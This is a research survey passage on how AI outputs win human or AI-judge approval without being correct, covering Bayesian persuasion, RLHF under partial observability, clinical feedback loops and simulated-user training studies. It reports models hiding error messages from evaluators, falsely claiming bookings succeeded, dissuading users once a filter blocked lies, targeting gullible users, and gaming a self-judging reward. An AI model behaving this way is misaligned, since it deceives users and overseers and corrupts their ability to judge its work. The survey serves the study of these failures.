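This is at least 50% as long as 0.7q is at most 0.3, so the prosecutor sets q to 3/7, or about 43%. Out of 100 defendants, the investigation incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge convicts all 60, knowing that half of them are innocent. At exactly 50% she is indifferent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts. A slightly lower q would make her prefer to convict, and the prosecutor would lose very few convictions.

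In terms of acceptance, the prosecutor's output is "guilty" in every case, and the judge accepts it by convicting. Accuracy is 30% and acceptance is 60%, so the gap is 30 percentage points. T is 100% and F is 30/70, or 43%. The judge makes the best decisions she can with the evidence she receives, so she isn't gullible. But the evidence doesn't help her, because she decides 70 of the 100 cases correctly, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without an investigation.

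Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, extend this model to an AI adviser that knows the answers to several yes-or-no questions. The adviser wants the human to guess "yes" as often as possible, and the human wants to guess correctly. If the answers are statistically independent, the adviser's best strategy leaves the human no more accurate than guessing from base rates. If they are correlated, that strategy can make the human more accurate, but it removes at most half the errors the human would make from base rates alone, so someone who would have been 70% accurate could reach at most 85%. In one example with six questions, the human's expected number of correct guesses rises by about 26%.

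The prosecutor benefits because the judge's decision is yes or no. A result that clears the defendant lowers her belief in guilt from 30% to zero, which doesn't hurt him, since she would have acquitted anyway. An incriminating result raises it to 50%, just enough for her to convict. By Bayes's rule, her average belief stays at 30% whatever investigation he designs. Here it is 0.4 × 0% + 0.6 × 50% = 30%.

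The size of the gap depends on whether an auditor records verdicts or confidence. If the auditor asked the judge how confident she was in each defendant's guilt, her confidence-weighted acceptance rate would be 30% and the gap would be zero. A fully rational confirmer can produce a gap in yes-or-no verdicts, but a gap in honestly reported confidence suggests that confirmers misjudge the base rate or how reliable the predictor's evidence is.

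The judge's threshold also limits the gap. If she required an 80% probability of guilt, the prosecutor could get convictions in at most 37.5% of cases (0.3/0.8), and the gap would shrink from 30 points to 7.5.

### If the judge doesn't know the design

The result depends on the judge knowing how the prosecutor designed the investigation. If she wrongly believes that the investigation always reveals the truth, he can choose one that incriminates everybody. She then convicts all 100 defendants and the gap is 70 points, unless she notices that the investigation incriminates far more people than the base rate of guilt implies.

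It also depends on the prosecutor committing to the design and reporting the result honestly. If he could say anything he liked after seeing the evidence, he would say "guilty" every time, so a rational judge would ignore him and acquit everyone. The gap would then be −30 points. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that, with a rational judge, no other form of communication gains the prosecutor more than committing to a design, so he can't do better than 60%. He can still reach 60% if he is allowed to withhold part of the result, as long as the judge can verify what he does report.

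Researchers disagree about which version resembles a language model. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) argues for "cheap talk", the economists' term for messages that don't directly affect the sender's payoff and come from someone who can't commit in advance. Its reason is that a language model usually gives advice after seeing the relevant input and can't bind itself to a policy that others can verify. In the standard cheap-talk model, by Crawford and Sobel, an adviser sees a number between 0 and 1 and wants the listener to pick a slightly higher one. The messages can credibly separate up to seven ranges of numbers if that difference, called the adviser's bias, is 0.01, but at most two if it is 0.12. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) argues for Bayesian persuasion instead, because RLHF shapes a model's text in advance to maximise a reward that correlates with what users believe.

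Each theoretical model fits part of the situation. A trained model's weights determine how it responds to each input, which resembles the prosecutor's commitment. But a clinician doesn't usually know how often the lesion model labels a melanoma benign, or how convincing its reasons are when it does, so the judge's ceiling doesn't protect the clinician. Telling clinicians the measured T and F would help, but only until further training changes those values.

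### Looking good to someone who sees only part

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies evaluators who see only part of what an AI agent did and don't know its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions. An evaluator might read a log file without seeing the computer that produced it. From the log, the evaluator judges what could have happened and how likely each possibility is. The episode's apparent value is the average value of those possibilities, weighted by likelihood, and its true value is the value of what actually happened.

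Evaluators compare pairs of logs and tend to prefer the one with the higher apparent value. Standard RLHF treats these preferences as if the evaluators had seen everything. Lang and colleagues prove that, given unlimited comparisons, this method favours the policy with the highest average apparent value, meaning the one that looks best to evaluators on average.

They define an episode's overestimation error as the amount by which its apparent value exceeds its true value, and its underestimation error as the amount by which its true value exceeds its apparent value. Either error is zero if there is no such excess. They then define two ways a policy can compare badly with a reference policy. It shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error and average apparent value are both higher, and overjustification if its average underestimation error and average true value are both lower.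 Neither definition requires an intention to deceive. They illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who spends a whole supervision meeting describing last week's work, which informs the supervisor but leaves no time to plan the next steps.

The main theorem compares a policy that is best by true value, but not by apparent value, with one that is best by apparent value, but not by true value. Relative to the truly best policy, the best-looking one must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof starts from an identity that holds for every policy:

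average overestimation − average underestimation = average apparent value − average true value

Moving from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises the apparent value and lowers the true value, so the right-hand side goes up. The left-hand side must then go up too, which requires overestimation to increase or underestimation to decrease. Either change, combined with the higher apparent value and lower true value, meets one of the definitions.

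If outputs are either correct or wrong and the confirmer is certain of every verdict, this identity becomes the formula for the acceptance gap. The average overestimation is (1 − c)F, the share of outputs wrongly accepted, and the average underestimation is c(1 − T), the share wrongly rejected. The theorem doesn't imply that F will rise, because the share of outputs wrongly accepted can also grow if the predictor makes more mistakes and confirmers accept the same proportion of them.

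The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observation. It also assumes that evaluators make a particular kind of random error when choosing between logs, so that their preferences are more consistent when the logs differ more in apparent value. The theorem doesn't apply if one policy is best by both measures. The argument extends to direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. Such training can therefore reward looking good even if the developer collects the preferences only once.

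In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs software while an evaluator reads the log. The agent has installed a graphics driver, for a reward of 1, and can now try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics chips. Success adds 10 to the reward and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, so that a failed attempt looks the same in the log as no attempt. Hiding a failure subtracts another 1, because the evaluator dislikes it. Suppose half of all attempts succeed, and an evaluator who sees no mention of CUDA thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent hid a failure.

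| Policy | Average true value | Average apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Try CUDA and log any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |

A visible failure has a total value of −4, including the driver. A hidden failure has a total of −5, but the evaluator sees only a silent log, which is equally likely to mean −5 or 1, and so values it at −2. The evaluator therefore prefers hiding errors to logging them, and RLHF selects the policy that hides them. This is deceptive inflation, with an average overestimation error of 1.5.

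A more suspicious evaluator can prevent this. With these values, the agent no longer gains by hiding errors once the evaluator thinks a silent log is more than 5/6 likely to conceal a failure. Lang and colleagues confirmed the predicted threshold by training on a simulated evaluator's choices. But suspicion can cause overjustification. If only 10% of attempts succeed, the best policy is to stop after installing the driver. An evaluator who is 90% sure that a silent log conceals a failure gives stopping an apparent value of −4.4 and an attempt with logged errors −2.5. RLHF then selects the attempt, which will probably fail, because it shows that the agent isn't hiding anything.

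If the evaluator knew the agent's policy and applied Bayes's rule, the average apparent value would equal the average true value. An evaluator who knew that the agent always tried CUDA and hid its errors would be certain that a silent log meant failure. The apparent value of hiding would then fall from 4.5 to its true value of 3.0. The judge's average belief stays at 30% for the same reason. Her case still has a gap because she must either convict or acquit, whereas these evaluators' preferences reflect how good each result seems.

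Lang and colleagues also tried giving the training algorithm the evaluator's exact beliefs, so it could account for what the evaluator couldn't see. This produced the best policy in three of four test cases, but in the case shown in the table, the agent still hid its errors. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the evaluator's preferences couldn't show how much each kind of success was worth. Feedback given after someone had tried to use CUDA would reveal more about what happened.

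A gap doesn't show that the reward has selected the wrong policy. In another of the paper's examples, the action that looks best is the best, although it looks better than it is. In a third, the selected action looks worse than it is, but a better action is available and looks worse than the selected one.

None of these results predicts how large the gap will be in practice. The theorem compares the best possible policies after unlimited feedback, while a real training run has limited data and may never find the most convincing wrong outputs. Shapira and colleagues also assume unlimited data and exact optimisation. In the installation example, the size of the gap also depends on details the theorem doesn't specify. If 95% of attempts succeeded instead of 50%, RLHF would still select hiding, but the average overestimation error would fall from 1.5 to 0.15.

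## Training runs with simulated confirmers

In a working hospital or shop, someone has to find out separately whether each output was correct, and for many outputs no one ever does. Researchers can avoid this problem by simulating the confirmer and using items whose correct answers they already know. A simple rule or a language model judges the predictor's outputs, and the researchers train the predictor on those verdicts. They can then compare acceptance with accuracy throughout training, and repeat the training with a different confirmer to see what changes.

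### A loop without persuasion

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated a hospital that keeps retraining a model on records the model has already influenced. The model predicts whether a patient in intensive care will die. The data came from 31,269 stays at a Boston hospital, and about 10% of the patients died. Each update has four steps:

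1. The current model predicts death or survival for every patient in a new batch.
2. When the model predicts death for a patient who survived, the simulated clinician copies the prediction with probability γ, which changes the patient's label to "died".
3. Every other patient keeps the correct label.
4. The algorithm updates the model on these labels, then resets the risk score above which the model predicts death, aiming for a fixed rate of false alarms.

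The probability γ represents the clinician's trust in the model, with 100% meaning full trust. It is also the false acceptance rate for predictions of death, because it is the share of false alarms the clinician accepts. The model gives no reasons, and γ stays constant across updates, so the clinician never becomes easier to convince.

With full trust, the model's false alarm rate, the share of survivors it predicts will die, still rose from update to update. The paper calls this the false positive rate, but it is different from F, which measures how confirmers respond to the model's mistakes.

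A simplified example shows how the rise happens. Out of 1,000 patients, 100 die and 900 survive, and the model raises a false alarm for 20% of the survivors, or 180 people. The clinician copies all 180 into the records as deaths. The records now show 720 survivors and no false alarms. If the developers use these records to reset the model to a 20% false alarm rate, they will lower the threshold until it flags 144 of the 720. The model then flags 324 of the 900 real survivors, or 36%. After another round it flags 49%, although the rate measured against the records is 20% after each reset. Adam and colleagues set their threshold on the original and new data together. The original labels are correct, which slows the rise but doesn't prevent it.

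The AUC (area under the curve), a common measure of such models, can fail to show this at all. It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk score than a randomly chosen survivor. It depends only on how the model ranks patients, and in the example the ranking never changes, so the AUC stays constant while the false alarm rate more than doubles. Adam and colleagues saw this pattern when they updated a logistic regression, a simple linear model, 50 times.

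More flexible models can lose their ranking ability as well. Adam and colleagues updated a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) year by year. The version that learned from corrupted labels had a lower AUC than one trained on the earliest data and never updated, while the version that learned from correct labels had the highest AUC. A hospital that stops updating its model therefore avoids the loop but loses the benefit of new data.

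Less trusting clinicians slowed the loop. One variant set the clinicians' trust, γ, to 1 minus the model's false alarm rate. This helped with one type of model but not with the random forest. The simulated clinicians judged the model by its false alarms among the original training patients. The random forest's threshold had risen so much that it produced fewer false alarms in that group, so their trust increased while the model got worse on new patients.

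To detect the loop, the paper also proposes comparing the share of recorded deaths that the model predicted before deployment with the share after, using a t-test to check whether the difference is larger than chance would explain. If the model in the example predicts 70 of the 100 real deaths, its rate before deployment is 70%. Once the 180 false alarms are recorded as deaths, its apparent rate rises to 250 of 280, or 89%. A sudden rise like this is suspicious because the model's own predictions influenced the labels used to score it.

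The test needed between 20 and 440 new patients to detect the loop, depending on the set-up. With a model trained on 100 patients and an initial false alarm rate of 20%, it needed 30 new patients, and by then the false alarm rate had reached 45.6%. With 1,000 training patients, it needed 20 new patients, and the false alarm rate was still 19.2%. But the share of deaths predicted can also rise because the model has improved or because the new patients are easier to assess, so a positive result is a reason to check the labels but doesn't prove that the model corrupted them.

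### Error amplification

In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) called this loop error amplification and studied what makes it faster. A model's mistakes corrupt later labels, and each update reinforces those mistakes, until the model is predicting its own outputs. Its measured performance can seem stable or even improve, because the labels used to test it contain the same mistakes.

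Hospitals often test a model in a silent trial, in which clinicians don't see its predictions about current patients. The follow-up points out that such a trial can't detect error amplification, because a prediction nobody sees can't change a label. A good result in a silent trial is therefore little evidence of what will happen once clinicians see the predictions and the hospital retrains the model on the resulting labels.

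More powerful models were more vulnerable. A neural network with four hidden layers eventually outperformed logistic regression when the labels were correct, but with full trust and an initial false alarm rate of 20%, it deteriorated much faster than logistic regression because it could fit the corrupted labels more closely. Frequent updates worsened performance only if the developers discarded old data as they went. When they kept the original, correctly labelled patient data, the number of updates made no significant difference.

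Which mistakes a clinician corrects also matters. Adam and colleagues compared a model with a 20% false alarm rate, where half of the errors entered the records, with a model with a 10% rate, where all of them did. Both corrupted about the same number of labels at the first update, but the first model deteriorated less. The errors corrected in its case were a random selection. The second model made fewer errors only because it had a higher threshold, which removes borderline false alarms and leaves the ones the model is most confident about.

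Cleaning the data afterwards was difficult. On a credit-risk dataset, three methods for finding mislabelled items did no better than chance at identifying labels the model had corrupted. On the intensive-care data, the most effective remedy was a crude one, discarding every new patient the model had predicted would die. Colacci (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, also suggests that removing outcomes the model may have influenced could help. Adam and colleagues also propose measuring the model's influence directly by recording the clinician's opinion before the prediction appears and again immediately afterwards, for a random sample of patients.

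### Predictions that change their own outcome

In the case that motivated this research, the prediction affects the outcome itself, not just the label recorded for it. A model wrongly predicts that a very ill patient will die. The clinicians trust the prediction and give painkillers and comfort instead of treatment, and the patient dies. Any independent examiner would confirm that the record of the death is accurate, even though the prediction helped to cause the death.

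An auditor who compared predictions with deaths would count this one as correct. Blinding the examiner doesn't help, because the bias is in the outcome itself. The auditor needs to know whether the patient would have survived with treatment, which nobody can observe in an untreated patient. The simulation avoids this problem because the researchers start from the patients' real outcomes and change the labels themselves, so they always know which recorded deaths are false.

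Correct predictions can have the opposite effect, because acting on them can make them look wrong. If a model correctly warns that 100 patients will die without urgent care, and clinicians save 40 of them, only 60 of the warnings appear correct. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) analyses new risk scores fitted to outcomes that the old score has already influenced. The new score is miscalibrated, meaning that its stated risks don't match the real ones. Repeated updates can make performance worse even as the fitting methods improve. The 2022 follow-up treats this as a separate problem from error amplification, since this one starts with correct predictions.

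Both effects undermine outcome-based rewards too. Rewarding the intensive-care model for matching what happened would reward a false alarm that led to a death and penalise a warning that saved a life. The lesion model is less vulnerable to this problem, because calling a melanoma benign doesn't make it benign, and a biopsy taken soon afterwards can still reveal the mistake. If the auditor used five-year survival instead, the wrong diagnosis could affect the outcome by delaying treatment.

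### Ratings before and after the outcome

The simulated clinicians copy a prediction without forming an opinion about it, whereas the shoppers simulated by Liang and colleagues base their beliefs on what an assistant tells them. A shopper who gives a rating at the end of the chat is partly predicting how the purchase will turn out, so the assistant can raise the rating by making the shopper too optimistic. This no longer works once the shopper knows the outcome.

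Waiting for real purchases would be slow, so Liang and colleagues simulate the outcome as well. A language model simulates what the shopper would buy and whether the product would meet their needs, and the rater sees this before rating the assistant. The simulation can contain errors, but it doesn't take the assistant's claims as input, so the assistant can't improve the simulated outcome by describing a product falsely. Liang and colleagues also prove that, under standard assumptions about how people choose, the further ahead the rater sees, the closer the ratings come to those of someone who saw all the consequences.

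In the main experiment, a shop offers three versions of a product, and the shopper needs a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television. The assistant can see each product's features, but the shopper has to ask. Utility then measures how good the purchase was:

- 0 if the shopper buys nothing
- −1 if the product lacks the required feature
- the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, if the product has the feature

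A shopper who pays $1,860 for a suitable television when another suitable one costs $1,438 gets a utility of 0.77. This outcome is independently resolved because it is determined by the product table and the purchase, not by the shopper's opinion of the assistant.

The language model Llama-3.1-70B played the shoppers and compared pairs of conversations. Liang and colleagues used 10,000 of these comparisons to train smaller models as assistants. Some training runs used ratings given right after the chat, and others used ratings given after the rater learned whether the purchase met the shopper's needs. The training algorithms were proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an online method with a reward model, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs only the fixed set of comparisons. The table gives results for an assistant based on Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction ratings rescaled to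 run from −1 to 1.

| Algorithm | Ratings used in training | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After the outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily during training while utility fell sharply. A mean utility of −0.71 implies that at least 71% of shoppers bought a product without the feature they needed, because no other result scores below zero. With ratings given after the outcome, satisfaction and utility rose together.

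PPO produced a larger difference between satisfaction and utility than DPO, which fits the theory that online training gives a model more chances to find outputs that influence people. But DPO, which trained on a fixed dataset, also produced a large difference. These differences aren't acceptance gaps in percentage points, since satisfaction and utility measure different things and share a scale only because Liang and colleagues rescaled the ratings.

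In one conversation, a shopper wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution. The assistant trained on immediate ratings recommended one for $1,010 and said it had 8K, although the product information didn't specify the resolution. The other assistant recommended a $1,438 television that did have 8K.

Showing raters the outcome didn't remove every incentive to mislead them. In another example, a shopper needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, at $950 and $770. The assistant trained on later ratings mentioned only the $950 one. The rater learned that the purchase met the shopper's needs but not that a cheaper model also had the racks, so the omission didn't lower the rating. As in the theorem about evaluators who see only part of what happened, the assistant could still look better by leaving something out.

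### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then tested two of the trained assistants, both based on Llama-3-8B and trained with DPO, on 200 people recruited online. Each person used one of the assistants to shop in one of ten scenarios, decided whether to buy, and then rated the assistant. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose to keep or return the product. The regret rate is how often buyers chose to return it.

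| Measure | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings differ by only 0.05 points, and with about 100 people per assistant, chance alone could easily produce a difference of 0.2. The ratings therefore don't distinguish the two assistants, although people who used the first one wanted to return their purchases almost three times as often.

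Among people who used the first assistant, the immediate ratings also had no detectable correlation with utility, so they didn't show which of these shoppers had made a good purchase. The ratings did correlate with utility among people who used the second assistant. When the assistant's claims were unreliable, people couldn't tell from the conversation whether it had helped them.

The study has no group that used the original, untrained assistant, so it can't show how much of the low utility came from training on immediate ratings. The evidence that utility fell during training comes from the simulated shoppers. The purchases were imaginary, so a participant who read that a television lacked 8K resolution may have reacted differently from someone who had paid for the television.

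### A booking that always fails

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on simulated users' ratings. In each round, a language model played the users, talked with the chatbot and rated its replies from 1 to 10. The highest-rated sixteenth of conversations served as "thumbs up" examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as "thumbs down" examples. The chatbot trained on both groups before the next round.

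In one of their four settings, a user asks the chatbot to book something, such as a flight or theatre tickets, and the chatbot calls a booking tool that returns an error. The user can't see the tool or its error message, and tends to give a low rating if the chatbot mentions a problem. The researchers therefore know that any claim of a successful booking is false, without having to judge the conversation.

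The chatbot started as a version of Llama-3-8B with ordinary safety training. Within a few rounds, it learned to say that bookings had succeeded. It also learned to keep asking for details as if it hadn't tried to book yet, and to talk users out of the booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. That question contains no false claim, so an auditor who checked only whether the chatbot's statements were true would miss it.

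Williams and colleagues tried to prevent this by having another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from learning to falsely claim that bookings had succeeded, but it learned instead to discourage users from booking. The filter had removed the behaviour easiest to check. A fall in detected false claims could therefore mean that the chatbot had become more honest, or that it had switched to a tactic nobody was measuring.

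A real booking tool usually works, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that constant errors are unrealistic. If the tool failed 2% of the time, honest reports of success would earn most of the reward. A false report would still earn more than an honest one in the remaining 2% of cases, but training would have far fewer chances to reinforce it.

### Exploitable users inside an average

None of the users in the booking task can see the tool, so they all have the same weakness. In another setting, Williams and colleagues gave only some users a weakness. Simulated users tell a chatbot therapist about a temptation such as gambling or drug use. Most respond well to sensible advice, but "gameable" users give high ratings when the chatbot encourages the harmful behaviour. The chatbot receives a short profile of the user, which describes gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and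 the others as independent.

Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In a version where half the users were gameable and the profiles differed only in favourite colour, with no use of the word "gullible", the chatbot learned to target people who liked red. When the profiles and opening messages were identical, it had to work out each user's type from the conversation and made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

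An average can hide such a group. Suppose confirmers accept 40% of a predictor's wrong outputs, and training then finds a way to get 2% of the confirmers to accept 95%. The overall false acceptance rate becomes

0.02 × 95% + 0.98 × 40% = 41.1%

This is a rise of only 1.1 percentage points. At the usual 5% significance level, an auditor would need about 31,000 wrong outputs from each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the auditor knew which confirmers to look at, 20 wrong outputs from each checkpoint would be enough, because those confirmers would accept about 8 of the 20 before the change and 19 after it.

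An auditor who doesn't know the group can look at how often each confirmer accepts wrong outputs. Someone who accepts 40% of wrong outputs on average will accept 17 or more out of 20 in fewer than one case in 20,000, while someone who accepts 95% on average will accept that many 98% of the time. This check requires many verdicts from each person, which a website with millions of occasional users may not have.

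The calculation assumes that everyone receives wrong outputs equally often, but a model that targets users will give more wrong outputs to those who accept them. If a model serves 1,000 users, is normally wrong 25% of the time, and starts giving wrong outputs to all 20 exploitable users, accuracy falls from 75% to 73.5% and the false acceptance rate rises from 40% to 44%. Both changes are small enough to look like ordinary variation, even though the model now misleads almost all of those 20 users.

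Testing the model on other people may not reveal the problem either. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language on the chatbot trained with 2% gameable users, and its scores were no different from the original model's, but the tests didn't include the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour. Paid annotators are harder to target than users because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer, so it can learn only what works on annotators in general. But this also means that an audit that relies on hired confirmers could miss what the model does to its own users.

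### An AI judge that keeps approving

A confirmer can also be another copy of the predictor. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to solve school mathematics problems, using the model itself to judge its solutions. The judge reads the problem and the solution and is asked whether the answer is correct. The reward is the logarithm of the probability it gives to "yes". The judge doesn't see the correct answer, but the researchers have it, so they can measure accuracy throughout.

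At first, training with simulated confirmers worked about as well as training on the correct answers, raising accuracy from roughly 30% to over 90%. When Rentschler and Roberts continued training well past that point, the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed. The solutions had become formulaic repetitions of the final answer or assertions that it was the only logical conclusion.

In one example, a customer has ordered food worth $15 and needs to spend at least $18 to get free delivery, so the correct answer is $3. The trained model produced the answer 12 before doing any calculation, then gave the order total as $18 and wrote 18 − 18 + 12 = 12. A person checking the sum would probably notice the mistake, but the reward favoured solutions like this.

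The reward is an average of log-probabilities, so it doesn't give T and F directly. An auditor who has yes-or-no verdicts can still find a lower limit for F. Confirmers can't accept more than 100% of the correct outputs, so

F ≥ (acceptance − c) / (1 − c)

If a judge accepted 95% of solutions when only 20% were correct, F would be at least 94%.

The judge and the solver were the same model, so training changed both. The judge might have become more lenient, which would raise the reward even if the solutions were no more convincing. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because accuracy also peaked and then declined in other runs with two fixed judges, SmolLM3 and Gemma 3. Those judges couldn't become more lenient, so the solver must have changed what it showed them.

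A panel of judges didn't prevent the collapse. Rentschler and Roberts averaged the rewards from four models, three of which were fixed, and the solver eventually found wrong solutions that most of them approved. Agreement among several confirmers is therefore weak evidence that an output is correct if the predictor has trained on their combined rewards.

Showing the judge some correct answers worked much better. When the judge saw the correct answer for 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable during the long run. With 1%, it fell only slightly. The solver couldn't tell which problems the judge had answers for, so a trick that worked on unchecked problems would also appear on checked ones.

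The form of the reward may explain why so few checks were enough. Raising the probability of "yes" from 95% to 99% adds about 0.04 to the reward. If the judge sees the correct answer and gives a wrong solution only a 0.1% chance of being correct, the reward is −6.9. A 1% chance of this lowers the average reward by about 0.07, which is more than the trick adds. A reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection would penalise a failed trick much less, so a 1% chance of a check might not be enough.

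The checked problems were also a fair sample of all the problems, and their answers were certain. Biopsied lesions aren't a fair sample of all lesions, so a model checked only by biopsy could still learn to get wrong calls accepted on lesions that look harmless.

### Where simulated confirmers may mislead

Simulation lets researchers change one part of the training and keep the rest the same. Liang and colleagues changed what raters knew when rating, and utility went from negative to positive. Rentschler and Roberts changed how often the judge saw the answer, and the collapse disappeared. In a real deployment, the users, the items and the model often change at once, so it is much harder to tell what caused a rise in acceptance.

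But these experiments can't show how often the same thing happens with people, because the researchers choose how the confirmer behaves. Adam and colleagues describe full trust as a worst case. When simulated users dislike hearing about a booking error, that rating comes from a language model following the researchers' instructions. Williams and colleagues argue that their results matter even if only a small minority of real users give such ratings, which is plausible, but the size of that minority is an assumption.

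When one language model plays every user, the users all have similar weaknesses. A phrase that works on one simulated shopper will probably work on the next, so a chatbot may learn it faster in training than it would with a varied group of people. Llama-3-8B played both the chatbot and the user in the booking task, so the chatbot may have been able to predict fairly well from the start what its simulated users would like.

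In other ways, simulated users can be harder to fool than people, because they don't get tired and they read the whole message. But they don't remember that the last booking failed or warn their friends about the chatbot. A real customer who arrives at an airport without a ticket will probably trust the next confirmation less. Most of these simulations leave out such learning. The variable-trust experiment with the intensive-care models shows that including it can help one model and fail with another.

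The measure of truth can also have weaknesses. The mathematics problems and the product table have definite answers, but in the therapy conversations GPT-4o-mini judged whether the chatbot had behaved harmfully. It didn't count encouraging someone to overeat or overspend as harmful unless it was told that the user was gullible. Williams and colleagues estimate that, without this information, it would label only about 85% of replies harmful at most, even if all of them were.

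Liang and colleagues compared their simulated shoppers with people. In ten scenarios with 30 participants each, the language model preferred the same shop as the majority every time, and its purchasing decisions matched people's 95% of the time. But with only ten scenarios, a simulator that agreed with the majority just 74% of the time would still match the majority in all ten about once in 20 attempts. Comparing the model with majorities also hides any minority that reacts differently, and the therapy chatbot learned to exploit that kind of group.

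The size of the effect also seems to differ between simulated shoppers and people. Simulated shoppers gave the Llama-2 assistant trained with DPO on immediate ratings the equivalent of 4.9 out of 5, with a utility of −0.51. People gave the Llama-3 assistant trained in the same way 3.74, with a utility of −0.16. The comparison is rough because the assistants were different, but it suggests that people were harder to please and made fewer bad purchases than the simulated shoppers. Wen and colleagues measured the effect of training on human confirmers more directly, by having people judge a model's answers before and after RLHF.

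## A training study with human evaluators and its re-analysis

Wen and colleagues trained language models with RLHF and paid people to judge the models' answers from before and after the training. People accepted more of the answers from after the training, although the models were hardly any more accurate. The study appeared in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and other researchers treated it as evidence about ordinary RLHF. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), for example, calls it a "powerful, real-world demonstration" of what a badly specified reward can do. But a re-analysis of the code later found that, on one of the study's two tasks, the model's input usually contained too little of the text to work out the right answer.

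### Two tasks and three measures

The reading task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Wen and colleagues kept two of the four options for each question, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to choose one and write an argument for it. Three to five people with no time limit had settled the correct option when the dataset was built, so the outcome was resolved independently of the model's argument.

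The programming task came from APPS, a set of algorithmic problems. The model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, 34 on average.

The study measured correctness, the evaluators' verdicts, and the training reward. The reward stood in for the verdicts because paying people to judge every training answer would have been too expensive. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models in separate runs. The general one was trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts. The task-specific one was trained on people's judgments of answers and arguments in an earlier reading study.

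For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the problem's two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This imitated people in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward's correlation with evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation between two people's verdicts (0.63). True correctness correlated less strongly with the verdicts (0.49).

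Wen and colleagues used two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama-2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming. They first fine-tuned each model to imitate example answers, then trained it on the reward with PPO.

### What the evaluators accepted

For each task, people judged both model versions' answers to 250 questions. The 35 reading evaluators were mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They had three minutes per answer and could see the passage. The 10 programming evaluators studied computer science or electronic engineering and had ten minutes per program, which they could run on their own tests. Nobody judged the same question twice or knew which version had produced an answer. After a practice phase, Wen and colleagues dropped 10 of the 45 people hired for reading and 10 of the 20 hired for programming, including some who agreed with the model blindly. The remaining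 evaluators were probably harder to fool than ordinary users.

An answer counted as accepted if the evaluator was more than 50% confident in it. In the table, the error rate is the share of all verdicts that were wrong.

| Experiment | Change in acceptance | Error rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
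| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. With the general reward model, it fell by 1.8 points, so the acceptance gap widened by 11.2 points.

The error rate is the sum of wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, and the gap is wrong acceptances minus wrong rejections. With the general reward model, the error rate rose by 7.4 points and the gap by 11.2, so the share of all answers that people wrongly accepted must have risen by 9.3 points, and the share they wrongly rejected must have fallen by 1.9. About half the answers were correct, so the true acceptance rate, which is the share of correct answers that people accepted, rose by at most about 4 points.

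Assuming correctness didn't change in the other two experiments, wrong acceptances rose by about 11 points for reading and 14 for programming. Wrong rejections rose by about 5 points for reading and stayed level for programming. The evaluators must have become worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. If they had only become more lenient, they would also have accepted more of the correct answers, and they mostly didn't.

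### Questions the model got wrong both times

The false acceptance rates in the table cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Otherwise, the rates could rise just because training fixed the questions on which people easily catch mistakes.

In the reading task, only the argument could differ between the two versions, so the rise in false acceptance measures the effect of persuasion fairly directly. The programming result may partly reflect bugs that were harder to find.

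The restriction leaves out questions that only one version got wrong. With the general reward model, the changes in acceptance, correctness and error imply that false acceptance over all wrong answers rose by roughly 15–19 points, less than the 23.5 points in the table. The restricted sample also has only about 100 questions per experiment. If each answer received one verdict, the 95% interval around the 23.5-point rise extends about 13 points in either direction. The rise is very unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

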